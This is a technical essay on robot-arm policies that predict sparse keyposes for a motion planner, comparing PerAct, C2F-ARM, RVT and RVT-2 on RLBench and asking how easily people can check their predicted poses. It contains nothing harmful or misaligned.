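# Keyposes and waypoints as sparse, human-checkable robot actions

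## How a robot arm's actions can be written down

A robot manipulation policy is a program, today nearly always a trained neural network, that takes in camera images and a goal and outputs movements for a robot arm. Most policies issue many commands a second, each moving the arm a little. A smaller group predicts only where the gripper should be at the next important moment and leaves the movement in between to other software. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 82 papers, makes this the first division in its classification, separating policies that generate actions from "task planners", which predict things like key poses and rely on motion planning to carry them out.

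The smaller family outputs a short list of gripper poses, and a person can picture each one in the scene. To open a drawer, for example, the arm approaches the handle, grasps it and pulls.

### Poses and joints

Engineers call the gripper at the end of an arm its end effector. The end-effector pose is the gripper's position and orientation in space, with three numbers for each. The gripper state is one more value, usually open or closed. A keypose is a pose with a gripper state at a moment that matters to the task, such as a grasp or a release. "Waypoint" is a looser term for any state the motion should pass through, whether or not anything happens there.

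An arm's motors turn joints, but a pose contains no joint angles. Inverse kinematics calculates joint angles that would produce a desired pose. The Franka Panda, a common research arm, has seven joints, one more than a six-number pose strictly requires, so a reachable pose usually has a whole range of solutions, just as a person gripping a door handle can still swing their elbow. Each solution gives only the final posture. A motion planner computes a path through joint positions from the arm's present state to the target, avoiding obstacles where the task demands it. Many planners search by random sampling, so the same target can yield different paths. Some systems replace the planner with a trained network, called a learned motion model.

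### Copying a demonstration

Policies of both families mostly learn from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of the task being done successfully, with the camera images and the state of the arm at every time step. A person may steer the arm by remote control or move it by hand, and in simulation a program can produce the recording. Behaviour cloning then trains the policy to reproduce what the demonstrator did at each step, given what the robot observed at that step.

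A well-known weakness of the method is that its errors compound. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left on its way to the drawer handle, the next prediction is a little worse because no demonstration started from there, and the arm moves further from anything in the training data. *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this error as growing quadratically with the length of the episode, since nothing in the data corrects the drift. An obvious response is to make fewer predictions.

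### One drawer, two descriptions

Dense actions are commands for every control step. At 50 steps a second, a robot that takes ten seconds to open a drawer needs 500 commands, each with a target for every joint. A single command means little to an onlooker, since it might turn the elbow by only a fraction of a degree. Policies usually predict these commands in blocks called action chunks, and the robot executes some or all of a chunk before the policy receives a new observation.

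*RVT-2* (Goyal, Blukis and colleagues, 2024) describes the same movement with three poses: a pre-grasp pose at the handle, a grasp pose, and a pull pose. The gripper arrives open, closes on the handle and stays closed through the pull. The policy predicts one keypose at a time. It observes the scene and predicts the next keypose, and a motion planner moves the arm there. This cycle repeats until the task succeeds or the allowed steps run out.

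Each prediction may also include a collision flag, which specifies whether the planner must avoid contact with the scene. *Perceiver-Actor* (Shridhar et al., 2022), the paper that introduced the policy PerAct, gives the example of opening a drawer. The arm should touch nothing on its way to the handle, but it must make contact to pull the drawer open, so the two movements need different flag values.

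Three poses don't specify the arm's speed or path, how hard the fingers squeeze, or what to do if a drawer sticks.

### RLBench

Much of the evidence about keyposes comes from one simulated test bed, *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019). It has 100 tasks for a Franka Panda arm fixed to a wooden table, from reaching for a target to emptying a dishwasher. It accepts actions in several forms, including joint positions, joint velocities, torques and end-effector poses, so it can run both dense and sparse policies. It gives a reward only when the task is complete.

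Shridhar and colleagues chose 18 of the tasks, with 249 variations in total, and later work adopted the same setup. Each task has 25 test episodes, each limited to 25 predicted actions and scored 0 or 100 with no partial credit. The drawer task has three variations, one per drawer, and succeeds only if the right drawer is fully extended. An arm that pulls the right drawer most of the way out therefore scores 0, the same as an arm that never moves. With 25 episodes per task, one lucky or unlucky episode changes the task's score by four points.

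*Hi3R-VLA* (2026) uses a different set of ten RLBench tasks but still predicts keyframe actions, with the same limit of 25. Its evaluation counts every motion planner failure as a failed episode, so the score measures the policy and the planner together.

RLBench favours sparse poses because its demonstrations come from a motion planner that moves the arm through waypoints the task's designer placed by hand. A method that reduces these recordings to a few keyposes is partly recovering those waypoints, so its success on RLBench is weaker evidence of how well it would work on tasks that people demonstrate freehand.

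### How much shorter

Each keypose comes from one time step of a demonstration, called a keyframe. In the 18-task setting, an episode has between 2 and 17 keyframes. Turning a tap takes 2, opening a drawer averages 3.0 and stacking blocks averages 14.6. PerAct writes each keypose as eight values (three for position, three for rotation, the gripper state and the collision flag), so an average drawer-opening episode takes 24 numbers.

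Shi and colleagues give figures for dense actions in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot arm passes a cube to a second arm, and in the second, the two arms fit a peg into a socket. The demonstrations last 400 to 500 steps at 50 steps a second, with 14 joint targets at each step, so eight to ten seconds of movement takes 5,600 to 7,000 numbers to write down.

The gap is real, but this comparison exaggerates it, because the keypose figures come from one arm doing mostly simple tasks and the others come from two arms doing delicate ones. Counting numbers also overstates how many decisions a policy makes if it predicts several actions at once. Shi and colleagues mention chunks of up to 100 actions, and a policy that executed such chunks in full would need only five predictions for a 500-step task.

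*SOLVE* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by writing the same recordings both ways. It uses 57,534 successful episodes from DROID, a collection in which people remotely operated real Franka arms. The method kept the first and last poses and every grasp or release, joined them with straight lines, and added poses until the lines stayed within 2 cm and 10 degrees of the recorded motion. A grasp or release took a median of 96 recorded actions, which the method replaced with 6 poses. *SOLVE* calls all six keyposes, although some only mark a bend in the path and would be waypoints in the stricter vocabulary. Counting these as keyposes helps explain why *SOLVE* has six per grasp or release, while the drawer example has three for the whole task.

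### What a token stands for

In a language model, a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Robotics researchers borrowed the term when they began to build policies on pretrained vision-language models. In these vision-language-action models (VLAs), an action token is one unit of output that stands for part of an action. The size of that part varies widely. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for eight kinds of output ranging from a sentence describing the plan to a raw motor command. A keypose is a token in this broad sense, and it is unusually easy for a person to read because software can draw it in the scene, for example as a gripper at a drawer handle.

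The simplest numerical tokens come from binning. The tokenizer divides the range of each action dimension into equal bins, usually 256, and produces one token per dimension per time step. A chunk of H steps with D dimensions needs H × D tokens. Each token has a plain physical meaning, such as which bin a joint's value falls in at one time step, but a person would need all D tokens for that step to know where the arm is.

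Binning also makes learning hard at high control rates. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a smooth curve through four given points, and sampled the curve at 25 to 800 steps. The curve was equally complex at every sampling rate, but with binned tokens the error rose as the sampling got finer, until the network just copied the first value. Neighbouring tokens had become so alike that the network learned almost nothing from predicting the next one.

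Their remedy, also called FAST, compresses the chunk before training. It applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images, to each action dimension d:

Â(k, d) = Σₜ A(t, d) · cos( (π/H)(t + ½)k ),  t = 0, …, H − 1

Here A(t, d) is the action at step t in dimension d, and k is the frequency. The tokenizer scales and rounds the coefficients, which turns most of them into zeros, then lists the low frequencies first and merges common combinations into single tokens. Nobody can draw such a token in the scene, because each coefficient is a sum over all H time steps. Changing one coefficient shifts the movement in its dimension throughout the chunk, and after merging, a single token can affect several dimensions.

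DROID happens to appear in both compression studies, which allows a rough comparison for one second of the same kind of data:

| Form of output | Units per second | What one unit fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Binned tokens (Pertsch and colleagues) | 105 | One dimension at one time step |
| FAST tokens (Pertsch and colleagues) | 29 on average | Part of the movement's shape over the whole second |
| Poses joined by straight lines (Li, Zhou and colleagues) | About 1 | Where the gripper should be, how it is turned, how far it is open |

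FAST preserves the timing of the movement about as accurately as binning does, while the straight lines discard timing and allow errors of up to 2 cm.

Learned tokenizers compress actions further. An encoder network turns the chunk into a few vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed set of codes, and a decoder rebuilds the actions. *NAT* (Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang, 2026) points out that with most tokenizers the robot has to wait for the complete sequence before it can decode any action. Its own tokenizer avoids this by writing 32 steps of a seven-dimensional action as 14 tokens in time order, the first four of which are enough to decode the first eight steps. *OAT* (2026) instead orders its tokens by level of detail, so that early ones give the rough shape of the whole chunk and later ones refine it. The 2025 VLA survey lists "Uninterpretable" among the limitations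 of learned codes in general.

That verdict is a little too strong for frequency-based tokens. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, converted a user's chosen direction into FAST tokens and replaced the start of the policy's own sequence with them. The arm fetched the block in the intended direction in 38% of trials with one substituted token and in every trial with two. Substitutions later in the sequence had less effect on which block the arm chose, so early tokens evidently determine the overall movement. But users pressed direction keys, which software translated into tokens, so the experiment shows that people can steer the arm through these tokens but not that they can read them.

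People can still see what a dense policy plans to do, because software can draw the path once the decoder has rebuilt the chunk. In FAST, that path covers one second, so for a slow arm it might end halfway to the drawer.

### From taught poses to a dispute

Since long before neural policies, factory programmers have taught robot arms by moving them to a few positions and saving each one. The machine then connects the saved poses. *Keyframe-based Learning from Demonstration* (Akgun, Cakmak, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) turned this practice into a learning method. It defined keyframes as a sparse set of points that produces the skill when the robot visits them in order. The method grouped matching keyframes from several demonstrations, and the robot moved smoothly from group to group.

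Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2011), in *Augmenting Kinesthetic Teaching with Keyframes*, asked 34 people to teach a humanoid robot by recording whole movements and by saving single arm positions, called keyframes. For skills with a physical goal, such as closing a box or inserting a block, 16 people fully succeeded with whole movements and 9 with keyframes. Whole movements did well mainly when one demonstration was enough. Only 1 of the 14 people who gave several whole-movement demonstrations succeeded, compared with 4 of the 23 who gave several keyframe demonstrations. Whole movements failed in these cases because the recordings did not line up in time and the learning method averaged mismatched parts together.

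The keyframe teachers often forgot to save the positions that would take the arm around an obstacle, so the robot ran into things. They had steered the arm along a safe path and did not foresee that it would go straight to the goal. After seeing a collision, they corrected the mistake and did not repeat it. They also had no control over speed, so some saved a string of nearly identical positions to slow the arm down. The researchers proposed using keyframes to move the arm into position and recorded movements for parts like scooping, where the skill is in following a particular path.

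Most of the present dispute is already visible in that study. One question is whether a few poses are enough to specify an action. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that they usually are, and report that over 91% of the gripper's travel in their recordings lies on straight segments longer than 5 cm. But this figure weights movement by distance, so in the drawer task the long approach would dominate it and the last centimetres, where the fingers close round the handle, would barely count. Pertsch and colleagues raise a different objection to policies that output sub-tasks or keypoints, which is that someone has to design the low-level controller that executes these outputs, and this limits how general the policies can be.

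A few poses may not be enough for a person to check what the arm will do. Shridhar and colleagues watched PerAct's predictions live on their real robot to make sure the next action was safe before the arm carried it out. But the people teaching Akgun's robot chose every keyframe themselves and still misjudged what the arm would do between them. Someone supervising a policy like PerAct doesn't choose the poses and sees only the next one.

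## The case for predicting only the next keypose

The early papers argue for keyposes mainly as a way to learn from little data. That people can check them was a side benefit. A network that opens a drawer in three decisions has less to learn than one that needs 500, and fewer chances to drift into situations missing from its training data.

The argument also rests on motion planners, which can already move an arm from one pose to another around obstacles without any training. A policy that outputs every motor command has to use part of its demonstrations to relearn this skill. Planners also compute each path from the arm's current pose, so if one movement ends slightly off target, the next can still finish in the right place.

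Leaving the movement to a planner also gives the network more time for each prediction. A dense policy running at 50 steps a second has 20 milliseconds to compute each command, unless it predicts in chunks. A keypose policy predicts once per movement, which may take the arm seconds to complete, so it is practical to process the whole scene in three dimensions before every action.

### Scoring every place the gripper could go

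PerAct takes much of its design from ARM, a system that James and Davison (2021) trained by reinforcement learning in *Q-attention*. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. Random movements almost never complete an RLBench task and earn the reward, so ARM starts from demonstrations.

In ARM, one network scores every pixel of the camera image and picks the best. A second network takes a small crop around that pixel and outputs a gripper pose, and a planner then moves the arm there. With 100 demonstrations, ARM learned all eight of the RLBench tasks that James and Davison chose. Five other learning methods, including behaviour cloning, learned none of the tasks, even though they had the same demonstrations, keyframes and planner.

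Predicting sparse poses was not enough on its own. The other methods did this too, but they predicted each pose from the full image, while ARM first narrowed the image to a smaller region.

ARM's pose network still produced the position as continuous numbers. It learned by an actor-critic method, in which one network proposes an action and a second estimates how good it is, and such training is often unstable. *Coarse-to-Fine Q-attention* (James, Wada and colleagues, 2021) replaced this network with a choice from a list of positions. Its system, C2F-ARM, divides the space above the table into small cubes called voxels, estimates the eventual reward for moving the gripper to each one, and chooses the voxel with the highest estimate.

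A grid of the whole scene fine enough for grasping would have too many voxels, so C2F-ARM starts with a coarse grid of 16 × 16 × 16 and picks the best voxel. It then builds a second grid around that voxel, with the same number of voxels in a smaller volume. The best voxel in the last grid gives the position. The network also chooses a rotation, in steps of 5 degrees, and whether the gripper should be open or closed.

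A later version used two grids of 32 voxels to a side, the first covering a cubic metre and the second a 15 cm cube. It scores about 65,000 voxels to locate the gripper to within a voxel 0.47 cm wide. A single grid that fine over the whole cubic metre would need nearly ten million scores.

On the same eight tasks, James and colleagues gave C2F-ARM 10 demonstrations and every other method 100. C2F-ARM either beat ARM or matched it after much less training. The team then trained C2F-ARM from scratch on a real arm, with one depth camera and three demonstrations per task. It learned to take the lid off a saucepan in about 6 minutes and to turn on a light in about 42. Its training times for pulling a toy car, folding a towel and pulling a cloth from a shelf fell between those two.

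Three demonstrations is strikingly few, but the training time also included practice attempts, which behaviour cloning does not need. The test was also lenient. Training stopped after four successes in a row, which a policy that succeeds half the time would reach after 30 attempts on average.

James and Abbeel (2022), in *Coarse-to-fine Q-attention with Tree Expansion*, identified a weakness of zooming that they called "coarse ambiguity". Two similar objects can look identical in a coarse grid, so the network has to choose between them before zooming in far enough to distinguish them. To address this, they kept several high-scoring voxels and zoomed into each before choosing one. PerAct avoids the problem by using one fine grid instead of zooming.

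### How PerAct chooses a pose

PerAct learns by behaviour cloning alone, without trial and error. One network handles all 18 RLBench tasks, and a written instruction specifies which one to do.

In simulation, four cameras record colour and depth from the front, both shoulders and the wrist. Software fuses their images into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 voxels, each 1 cm wide. Each voxel holds ten numbers, which give its colour, its coordinates, its place in the grid and whether anything occupies it. The network also receives the gripper state, the positions of the two fingers and the current step number. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, converts the instruction into 77 vectors.

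The rest of the network is a transformer, which relates every item in a sequence to every other. A million voxels would be far too many items, so PerAct groups them into 8,000 patches, each five voxels to a side. The patches and the instruction together make 8,077 items, and an ordinary transformer would compare about 65 million pairs in every layer. PerAct instead uses a variant called a Perceiver, which first condenses the sequence into 2,048 vectors, called latents. Six layers then process only the latents, comparing about 4 million pairs each. Finally, the network spreads the result back over the patches and expands it to individual voxels.

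Each voxel then gets a score for how good it would be as the gripper's next position. These scores form the score map. The map includes voxels in empty air, which matters because a pre-grasp pose is usually in front of an object, not on its surface.

For the other outputs, the network pools the features of the whole grid into one vector. It uses this vector to score 72 five-degree bins for each of the three rotation axes, two options for the gripper and two for the collision flag. In total, PerAct computes 1,000,220 scores for each keypose. Shridhar and colleagues call these scores Q-values, the usual term for estimates of future reward, although PerAct's training involves no reward.

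A softmax turns the scores for each output into probabilities. For the position, the probability of voxel v is

p(v) = exp(Q(v)) / Σᵤ exp(Q(u)),

where the sum runs over all million voxels. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network puts high probability on what the demonstrator did:

L = −log p(voxel) − log p(rotation) − log p(gripper) − log p(collision flag)

PerAct predicts the next position by choosing among voxels, which helps when there are two good answers. If half the demonstrations grasp the left block and half the right one, a network that outputs coordinates directly might average them and aim for the gap between the blocks. PerAct can give both blocks a high score and pick one.

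At run time, the model picks the highest-scoring option for each output separately. The rotation scores come from features of the whole scene, so they don't depend on which voxel is chosen for the position. If two red blocks lie at different angles, this last step doesn't guarantee that the position and rotation belong to the same block.

The planner then moves the arm to the chosen pose, and the cycle repeats. On a real robot, the cycle continues until a person stops it.

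PerAct observes only the current scene, which is a problem when the scene doesn't show what has already happened. The notes released with the *Perceiver-Actor* code list pushing buttons as an impossible task because PerAct has no memory. PerAct still scored 48% on that task, presumably because some of the instructions name only one button.

### One keypose in numbers

Suppose a demonstrator grasps a block on a tabletop. The table below shows how PerAct would store the gripper's pose and the pose it would recover. Voxel numbers start from zero at one corner of the grid, and rotation bins start at −180 degrees.

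| Part of the pose | Demonstrated | Stored as | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 62.8 cm | 62 | 62.5 cm |
| y | 41.1 cm | 41 | 41.5 cm |
| z | 7.9 cm | 7 | 7.5 cm |
| Rotation about x | −179° | 0 | −180° |
| Rotation about y | 1° | 36 | 0° |
| Rotation about z | 47° | 45 | 45° |

If zero rotation means the gripper points straight up, then in the recovered pose it points straight down, turned 45 degrees about the vertical. The last two outputs are the gripper state, here closed, and the collision flag. The recovered position is 0.64 cm from the demonstrated one.

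Rounding a position to the centre of its voxel moves it by at most √3/2 cm, or about 0.87 cm, when the true position is at a corner. For rotation, the largest rounding error is 2.5 degrees on each axis. Any error in the network's predictions is additional. Shridhar and colleagues replayed the demonstrations with rounded poses to make sure that the grid was fine enough for the tasks.

There are 100³ × 72³ × 2 × 2 possible keyposes, or about 1.5 trillion, so specifying one takes about 40 bits. An average drawer-opening episode has three keyposes, so it takes about 120 bits. Ten seconds of dense commands for a seven-jointed arm, at 50 steps a second and 256 bins per joint, would take 28,000 bits. Most of those bits are redundant because neighbouring commands are nearly the same, so the learning problem shrinks by far less than the ratio of 28,000 to 120.

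Tasks vary a lot in how much precision they need. When PerAct used a coarser grid of 32 voxels to a side, each about 3 cm wide, its success at opening drawers fell from 80% to 28%, and at closing jars from 60% to 0%. Its success at sweeping dirt into a dustpan rose from 56% to 100%.

Using the same grid for the scene and the action also helps produce more training examples from a small set of demonstrations. During training, software shifts the scene and its keypose together by up to 12.5 cm in each direction and rotates them by up to 45 degrees about the vertical. The altered pair is still a valid example because the keypose moves with the drawer and still places the gripper at the handle.

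It's a good argument, but the published test of the rotations doesn't support it much. Averaged over the 18 tasks, PerAct scored 42.7% with rotations and 45.3% without. With 25 episodes per task, a gap that small could easily be chance. The effect differed by task. Without rotations, the score for placing a wine bottle on a rack rose from 12% to 48%, while the score for putting money in a safe fell from 44% to 32%.

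### Which moments count as keyframes

PerAct can imitate keyposes only after they have been picked out of the recordings. James and Davison treated a frame as a keyframe if the gripper state changed or the arm's velocity came close to zero. The first condition catches grasps and releases, and the second catches poses such as the pre-grasp, where the arm pauses before moving in.

Later papers describe the rule differently. *Perceiver-Actor* (PerAct) requires the arm to be nearly still and the gripper state to be unchanged. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on vision-language-action models that says it follows PerAct, also requires a nearly still arm but requires the gripper state to change. These descriptions can't both be right, and taken literally, each excludes an important moment. PerAct's wording leaves out the moment when the gripper closes on the handle, and *ROSA*'s leaves out the pause just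 before it.

PerAct very likely uses the original "or", so a gripper change counts even if the arm is still moving. Its released code is built on ARM's, and the code's notes describe the method as "heuristic" without restating the rule. *ROSA*'s pseudocode contradicts its prose. The pseudocode adds a keyframe whenever the gripper state changes, whether or not the arm is still. It adds still frames separately, unless it has just added one.

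PerAct's odd wording probably describes only the part of the rule about pauses. *AffordanceVLA* (2026) has one rule for the exact frame where the gripper opens or closes and a separate rule for pauses, which applies only while the gripper state is stable. A condition like that prevents a single grasp from being counted twice, as both a gripper change and a pause.

*AffordanceVLA* also adds rules, including one for the frame 30 steps before each gripper change and one for turning points where the arm slows down without stopping. James and Davison had predicted that harder tasks would need more conditions or a learned rule.

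The simple rule suits RLBench's planner-made demonstrations, in which the arm tends to stop at the poses that matter. Human demonstrations are less regular. If a person hesitates halfway to the drawer, the rule adds a meaningless keyframe, and if they reach for the handle in one smooth movement, it finds no pre-grasp pose.

### Getting more examples from each demonstration

A drawer recording with three keyframes would give only three training examples, so PerAct also uses the frames in between. It pairs the camera images from each frame with the pose at the next keyframe. Frames before the arm reaches the pre-grasp pose get that pose as their label, and frames from there to the grasp get the grasp pose. ARM introduced this relabelling and applied it to every fifth frame, so a 150-frame recording would give about 30 examples instead of three.

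In normal use, PerAct doesn't receive most of these in-between views as input, because it predicts only after the arm finishes a movement. Training on them still helps because they show the same correct answer with the arm in many places, which encourages the network to rely on the drawer rather than the arm's position.

The labels change abruptly at each keyframe. Just before the fingers close on the handle, the label is the grasp pose, and just after, it is the pull. The two scenes look almost the same. They differ most clearly in the gripper state and the finger positions, which PerAct receives as separate inputs. The training data also contains extra copies of the keyframes, another practice inherited from ARM. A guess in the notes with *Perceiver-Actor*'s code is that the copies are there to make keyframes come up more often in training.

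The choice of keyframes matters a great deal. Shridhar and colleagues retrained PerAct on the drawer task with keyframes picked at random and with keyframes at fixed intervals, and neither version opened a drawer. This is probably because most of these frames show the arm partway through a movement, at a point that nothing in the scene marks and that varies between demonstrations. The frames may also miss the grasp.

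This result covers one task. It is evidence that a sparse policy needs well-chosen poses, but it doesn't show that sparse poses are better than dense actions. Shridhar and colleagues call direct prediction of continuous actions "inefficient and noisy", but they don't compare their method with the same network trained to predict continuous actions.

### PerAct against its rivals

In the main experiment, Shridhar and colleagues trained one policy on all 18 tasks, with either 10 or 100 demonstrations per task. They used 25 validation episodes per task to choose the best saved version of each policy, then tested it on 25 new ones. The objects were the same as in training, but in new positions and combinations.

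The PerAct paper compares PerAct with two kinds of policy, C2FARM-BC and Image-BC. C2FARM-BC is C2F-ARM's network with an added language input, retrained by behaviour cloning. Like PerAct, it predicts keyposes from voxels, but it zooms in on part of the scene. Image-BC maps an image with depth directly to an action, without building a voxel grid. One version uses a convolutional network (CNN), which processes an image in small neighbourhoods, and the other uses a vision transformer.

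These are the success rates on six of the tasks:

| Task | Image-BC (CNN), 100 demos | C2FARM-BC, 10 demos | C2FARM-BC, 100 demos | PerAct, 10 demos | PerAct, 100 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 4% | 28% | 20% | 68% | 80% |
| Sweep to dustpan | 0% | 4% | 0% | 72% | 56% |
| Turn tap | 8% | 60% | 68% | 72% | 80% |
| Put item in drawer | 8% | 12% | 4% | 16% | 68% |
| Close jar | 0% | 28% | 24% | 32% | 60% |
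| Drag with stick | 0% | 72% | 24% | 36% | 68% |

PerAct beat C2FARM-BC in 25 of the 36 comparisons. Its average improvement was 1.33 times with 10 demonstrations and 2.83 times with 100. The gap widened partly because C2FARM-BC got worse on several tasks with more data. Shridhar and colleagues suspect C2FARM-BC's network was too small, since the extra demonstrations also added colours and positions to learn.

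Shridhar and colleagues also report a 34-fold gain over the image policies. The gain is so large mostly because the image policies hardly ever succeeded. PerAct averaged 42.7% with 100 demonstrations, which implies an average of a little over 1% for the image policies. The image policies also used only one camera view, while PerAct combined four.

PerAct succeeded only 16% of the time at putting groceries in a cupboard and 20% of the time at sorting shapes, and it never succeeded at the three tasks that require the most exact placement.

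Both PerAct and C2FARM-BC predict keyposes, so the difference between them must come from how they process the scene. A follow-up on the drawer task, where the three handles look identical and differ only in their position on the cabinet, helps explain this difference. PerAct opened the correct drawer more than 70% of the time, while every version of C2FARM-BC scored about 33%, the rate expected from guessing.

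The convolutional network is probably at fault along with coarse ambiguity, because one of those versions was still guessing even though it used a single grid of 64 voxels to a side, with no zooming. The network builds up its view from neighbouring voxels, whereas PerAct's transformer can relate a handle to the whole cabinet. PerAct needed the instruction to make use of this, and its success at opening the right drawer fell to 28% without it.

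PerAct learned from only 1,800 simulated demonstrations in its larger setting, but training took 16 days on eight graphics processors. The test set was also small. According to the notes with the code, it "should be larger than just 25 episodes".

### On a real arm

Shridhar and colleagues also trained PerAct from scratch on a real Franka Panda with one depth camera, using 53 demonstrations across seven tasks with 18 variations. The arm succeeded in 37 of 65 attempts. It was best at pressing a hand-sanitiser pump, with 9 successes out of 10 after only five demonstrations, and worst at sweeping beans, with 1 out of 5.

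To record a demonstration, a person used a virtual-reality controller to place a marker where the gripper should go, and a planner moved the arm there. The demonstrators were therefore choosing target poses, much as factory programmers do. Fifty-three demonstrations is a small number, but these were unusually well suited to training a keypose policy, and the same number of freehand recordings might not work as well.

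The most common failure was wrongly predicting whether the gripper should be open or closed. The gripper state is only one of the 40 bits, and a finer grid wouldn't fix this error. If the fingers open too early, the arm drops what it is holding and faces a scene that no demonstration contains. Making few predictions leaves fewer chances for this mistake, but a single mistake can still end the task.

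The notes with PerAct's code are more cautious than the headline number. They say that with 10 to 20 real demonstrations, PerAct should start to do something useful but will often pick the wrong object. They suggest 50 to 100 demonstrations for robust behaviour.

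## How later policies predict the pose more precisely

PerAct's voxels are 1 cm wide, which is too coarse for tasks like fitting a peg into place. Smaller voxels take much more computation, because halving their width gives eight times as many. Later policies still output a single keypose for a motion planner to reach, but they changed how the network predicts it and what a person can look at before the arm moves.

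### Flat pictures instead of voxels

*RVT* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the voxel grid with images, which get only four times as large when their resolution doubles. It first combines the depth cameras' recordings into a point cloud, a set of coloured points in space. It then draws the cloud from five virtual cameras placed above, in front of, behind and on either side of the workspace. One real camera is enough to produce all five images, although surfaces hidden from it will be missing.

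The pictures are orthographic, like an architect's plans, so an object appears the same size at any distance from the virtual camera. Each pixel holds seven numbers: three for colour, one for depth and three for the position of the point it shows. The position helps the network match the same point across pictures.

A transformer cuts each picture into 400 patches. Its first four layers relate patches within one picture, and the last four relate patches across all the pictures and to the instruction. It then outputs a heatmap that scores every pixel in each picture.

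One pixel doesn't fix a position in space. A pixel in the front view gives the height and the left-right position but not the depth. RVT therefore takes a dense set of candidate points throughout the workspace, finds the pixel where each one would appear in each picture, and averages the scores:

s(x) = (1/5) Σᵥ Hᵥ(πᵥ(x))

Here x is a candidate point, Hᵥ is the heatmap for view v, and πᵥ(x) is the pixel where x appears in that view. The gripper's next position is the point with the highest average.

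Five flat heatmaps are easier to inspect than a million voxels, but a person has to read them together. Suppose two blocks are equally good targets, one at the front left of the table and one at the back right. The front and back views each have bright spots on the left and right, and the side views each have them near the front and back of the table. The empty front-right corner lines up with a bright spot in all four of these views, so it gets four-fifths of the score of a real block, and a person can rule it out only by checking the view from above.

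RVT averaged 62.9% on the 18 RLBench tasks, against 49.4% for PerAct. Goyal and colleagues ran both models on the same episodes, five times each because the motion planner is random. They used PerAct's released model, which scored higher than the 42.7% reported in the original paper. Some tasks changed far more than the average. For example, PerAct's score for pushing buttons rose from 48% in the original paper to 92.8% in the new test. Scores from different papers may therefore differ for reasons other than the method.

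RVT did better than PerAct on 16 of the 18 tasks, and it trained in one day instead of 16 days on the same kind of hardware. One of the two exceptions was opening the drawer, which RVT did 71.2% of the time and PerAct 88.0%.

RVT's average depended heavily on the choice of pictures. It fell to 40.2% with ordinary perspective, in which distant objects look smaller, and to 35.8% with a single virtual view from the front. It reached at most 22.9% with views from the real cameras' positions. Three virtual views did almost as well as five, at 60.2%.

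### Zooming in before choosing

RVT still inserted the peg only 11.2% of the time. If its images span a metre, as PerAct's grid does, each pixel is about 4.5 mm wide and each patch is 5 cm wide.

RVT-2 predicts the pose in two stages. The network first finds an approximate position using three fixed views, from the top, front and right. Software then redraws the point cloud from three virtual cameras around that position, zoomed in by a factor of four, and the network predicts the final pose from these close-ups. Under the same assumption of a one-metre span, a pixel now covers about 1.1 mm. Zooming spreads the important part of the scene over many more patches, although it can't add detail that the depth cameras didn't record.

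In *RVT-2*, Goyal and colleagues report an average of 81.4% in both their results table and the table that tests each component. Their abstract rounds this to 82%, but their introduction gives 77.6%. Removing the zoom stage lowered the average by 17.5 points to 63.9%, almost exactly RVT's average. The other changes, including a custom program for drawing the pictures and lower-precision arithmetic during training, mostly made RVT-2 faster.

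Success rates improved most on tasks that need exact placement. They rose to 40% for inserting the peg, from 26.4% to 69% for stacking cups, and from 48% to 88% for screwing in a light bulb. Success at opening the drawer barely changed, at 74.0%. An earlier saved version of the same model had opened it 86% of the time, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that further training on all 18 tasks reduced performance on this one. On a real arm, small position errors still caused many of the failures.

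C2F-ARM also zoomed in, but its behaviour-cloning version did badly on these tasks. RVT-2 probably does better partly because its first view is much finer, at 224 pixels per side compared with 32 voxels or fewer for C2F-ARM. That should reduce ambiguity about where to zoom in. If RVT-2 still zooms in on the wrong object, it can't go back, because the close-ups leave out the rest of the table.

Anyone checking RVT-2's choice therefore needs both sets of heatmaps. The wide views show which block the policy is about to pick and whether another scored nearly as high. The close-ups show where on the block the gripper will go, but they could show one sharp bright spot even when the policy had nearly chosen a different block.

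### Two blocks at different angles

A more precise position doesn't help if the gripper arrives at the wrong angle. Like PerAct, RVT predicts rotation from features pooled over the whole scene, so it can combine the position of one block with the angle of another. Goyal and colleagues designed RVT-2 to avoid this error.

Suppose block A is square to the table, block B is turned by 45 degrees, and either will do. Half the demonstrations grasp A with the gripper at 0 degrees, and half grasp B with the gripper at 45 degrees. The best a network can do with separate scores is to give each position 50% and each rotation 50%. Multiplying these gives the right-hand column:

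| Grasp | Share of demonstrations | Implied by separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Block A, gripper at 0° | 50% | 25% |
| Block A, gripper at 45° | 0% | 25% |
| Block B, gripper at 0° | 0% | 25% |
| Block B, gripper at 45° | 50% | 25% |

In the two middle rows, the fingers close on the block's corners. PerAct and RVT choose the highest-scoring value for each output instead of sampling, but the scores here are nearly tied. Small details of the scene decide which value wins for each output separately, so the position and rotation could come from different blocks about half the time.

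Part of RVT's pooling weights the image features by the heatmap, so the features near the likely position count most. If the heatmap has one bright spot, the result is close to the features at that spot. With two equally bright spots, the pooling blends the features of both blocks, although this is the case where keeping them separate matters most.

RVT-2 chooses the position first and then reads the image features at that location to predict the rotation. The probability of a pose becomes

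p(position, rotation) = p(position) × p(rotation | position),

so choosing block A also selects the angle that suits A. Removing this feature lowered the 18-task average by 2.5 points, to 78.9%. (The paper's text says 4.2, but in its table that number belongs to a different change.) The effect is small, perhaps because most of the instructions specify a single target, such as the jar of a given colour. Stacking blocks is an exception, since the scene contains four blocks of the requested colour.

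### Scoring scattered points

*Act3D* (Gervet, Xian and colleagues, 2023) still scores positions in three dimensions, but it replaces the grid with sampled points, called ghost points, many of them in empty air. It samples and scores these points in three rounds, first in a cube about a metre wide, then in a ball 16 cm across around the highest-scoring point, and finally in a ball 4 cm across around the highest-scoring point in that ball.

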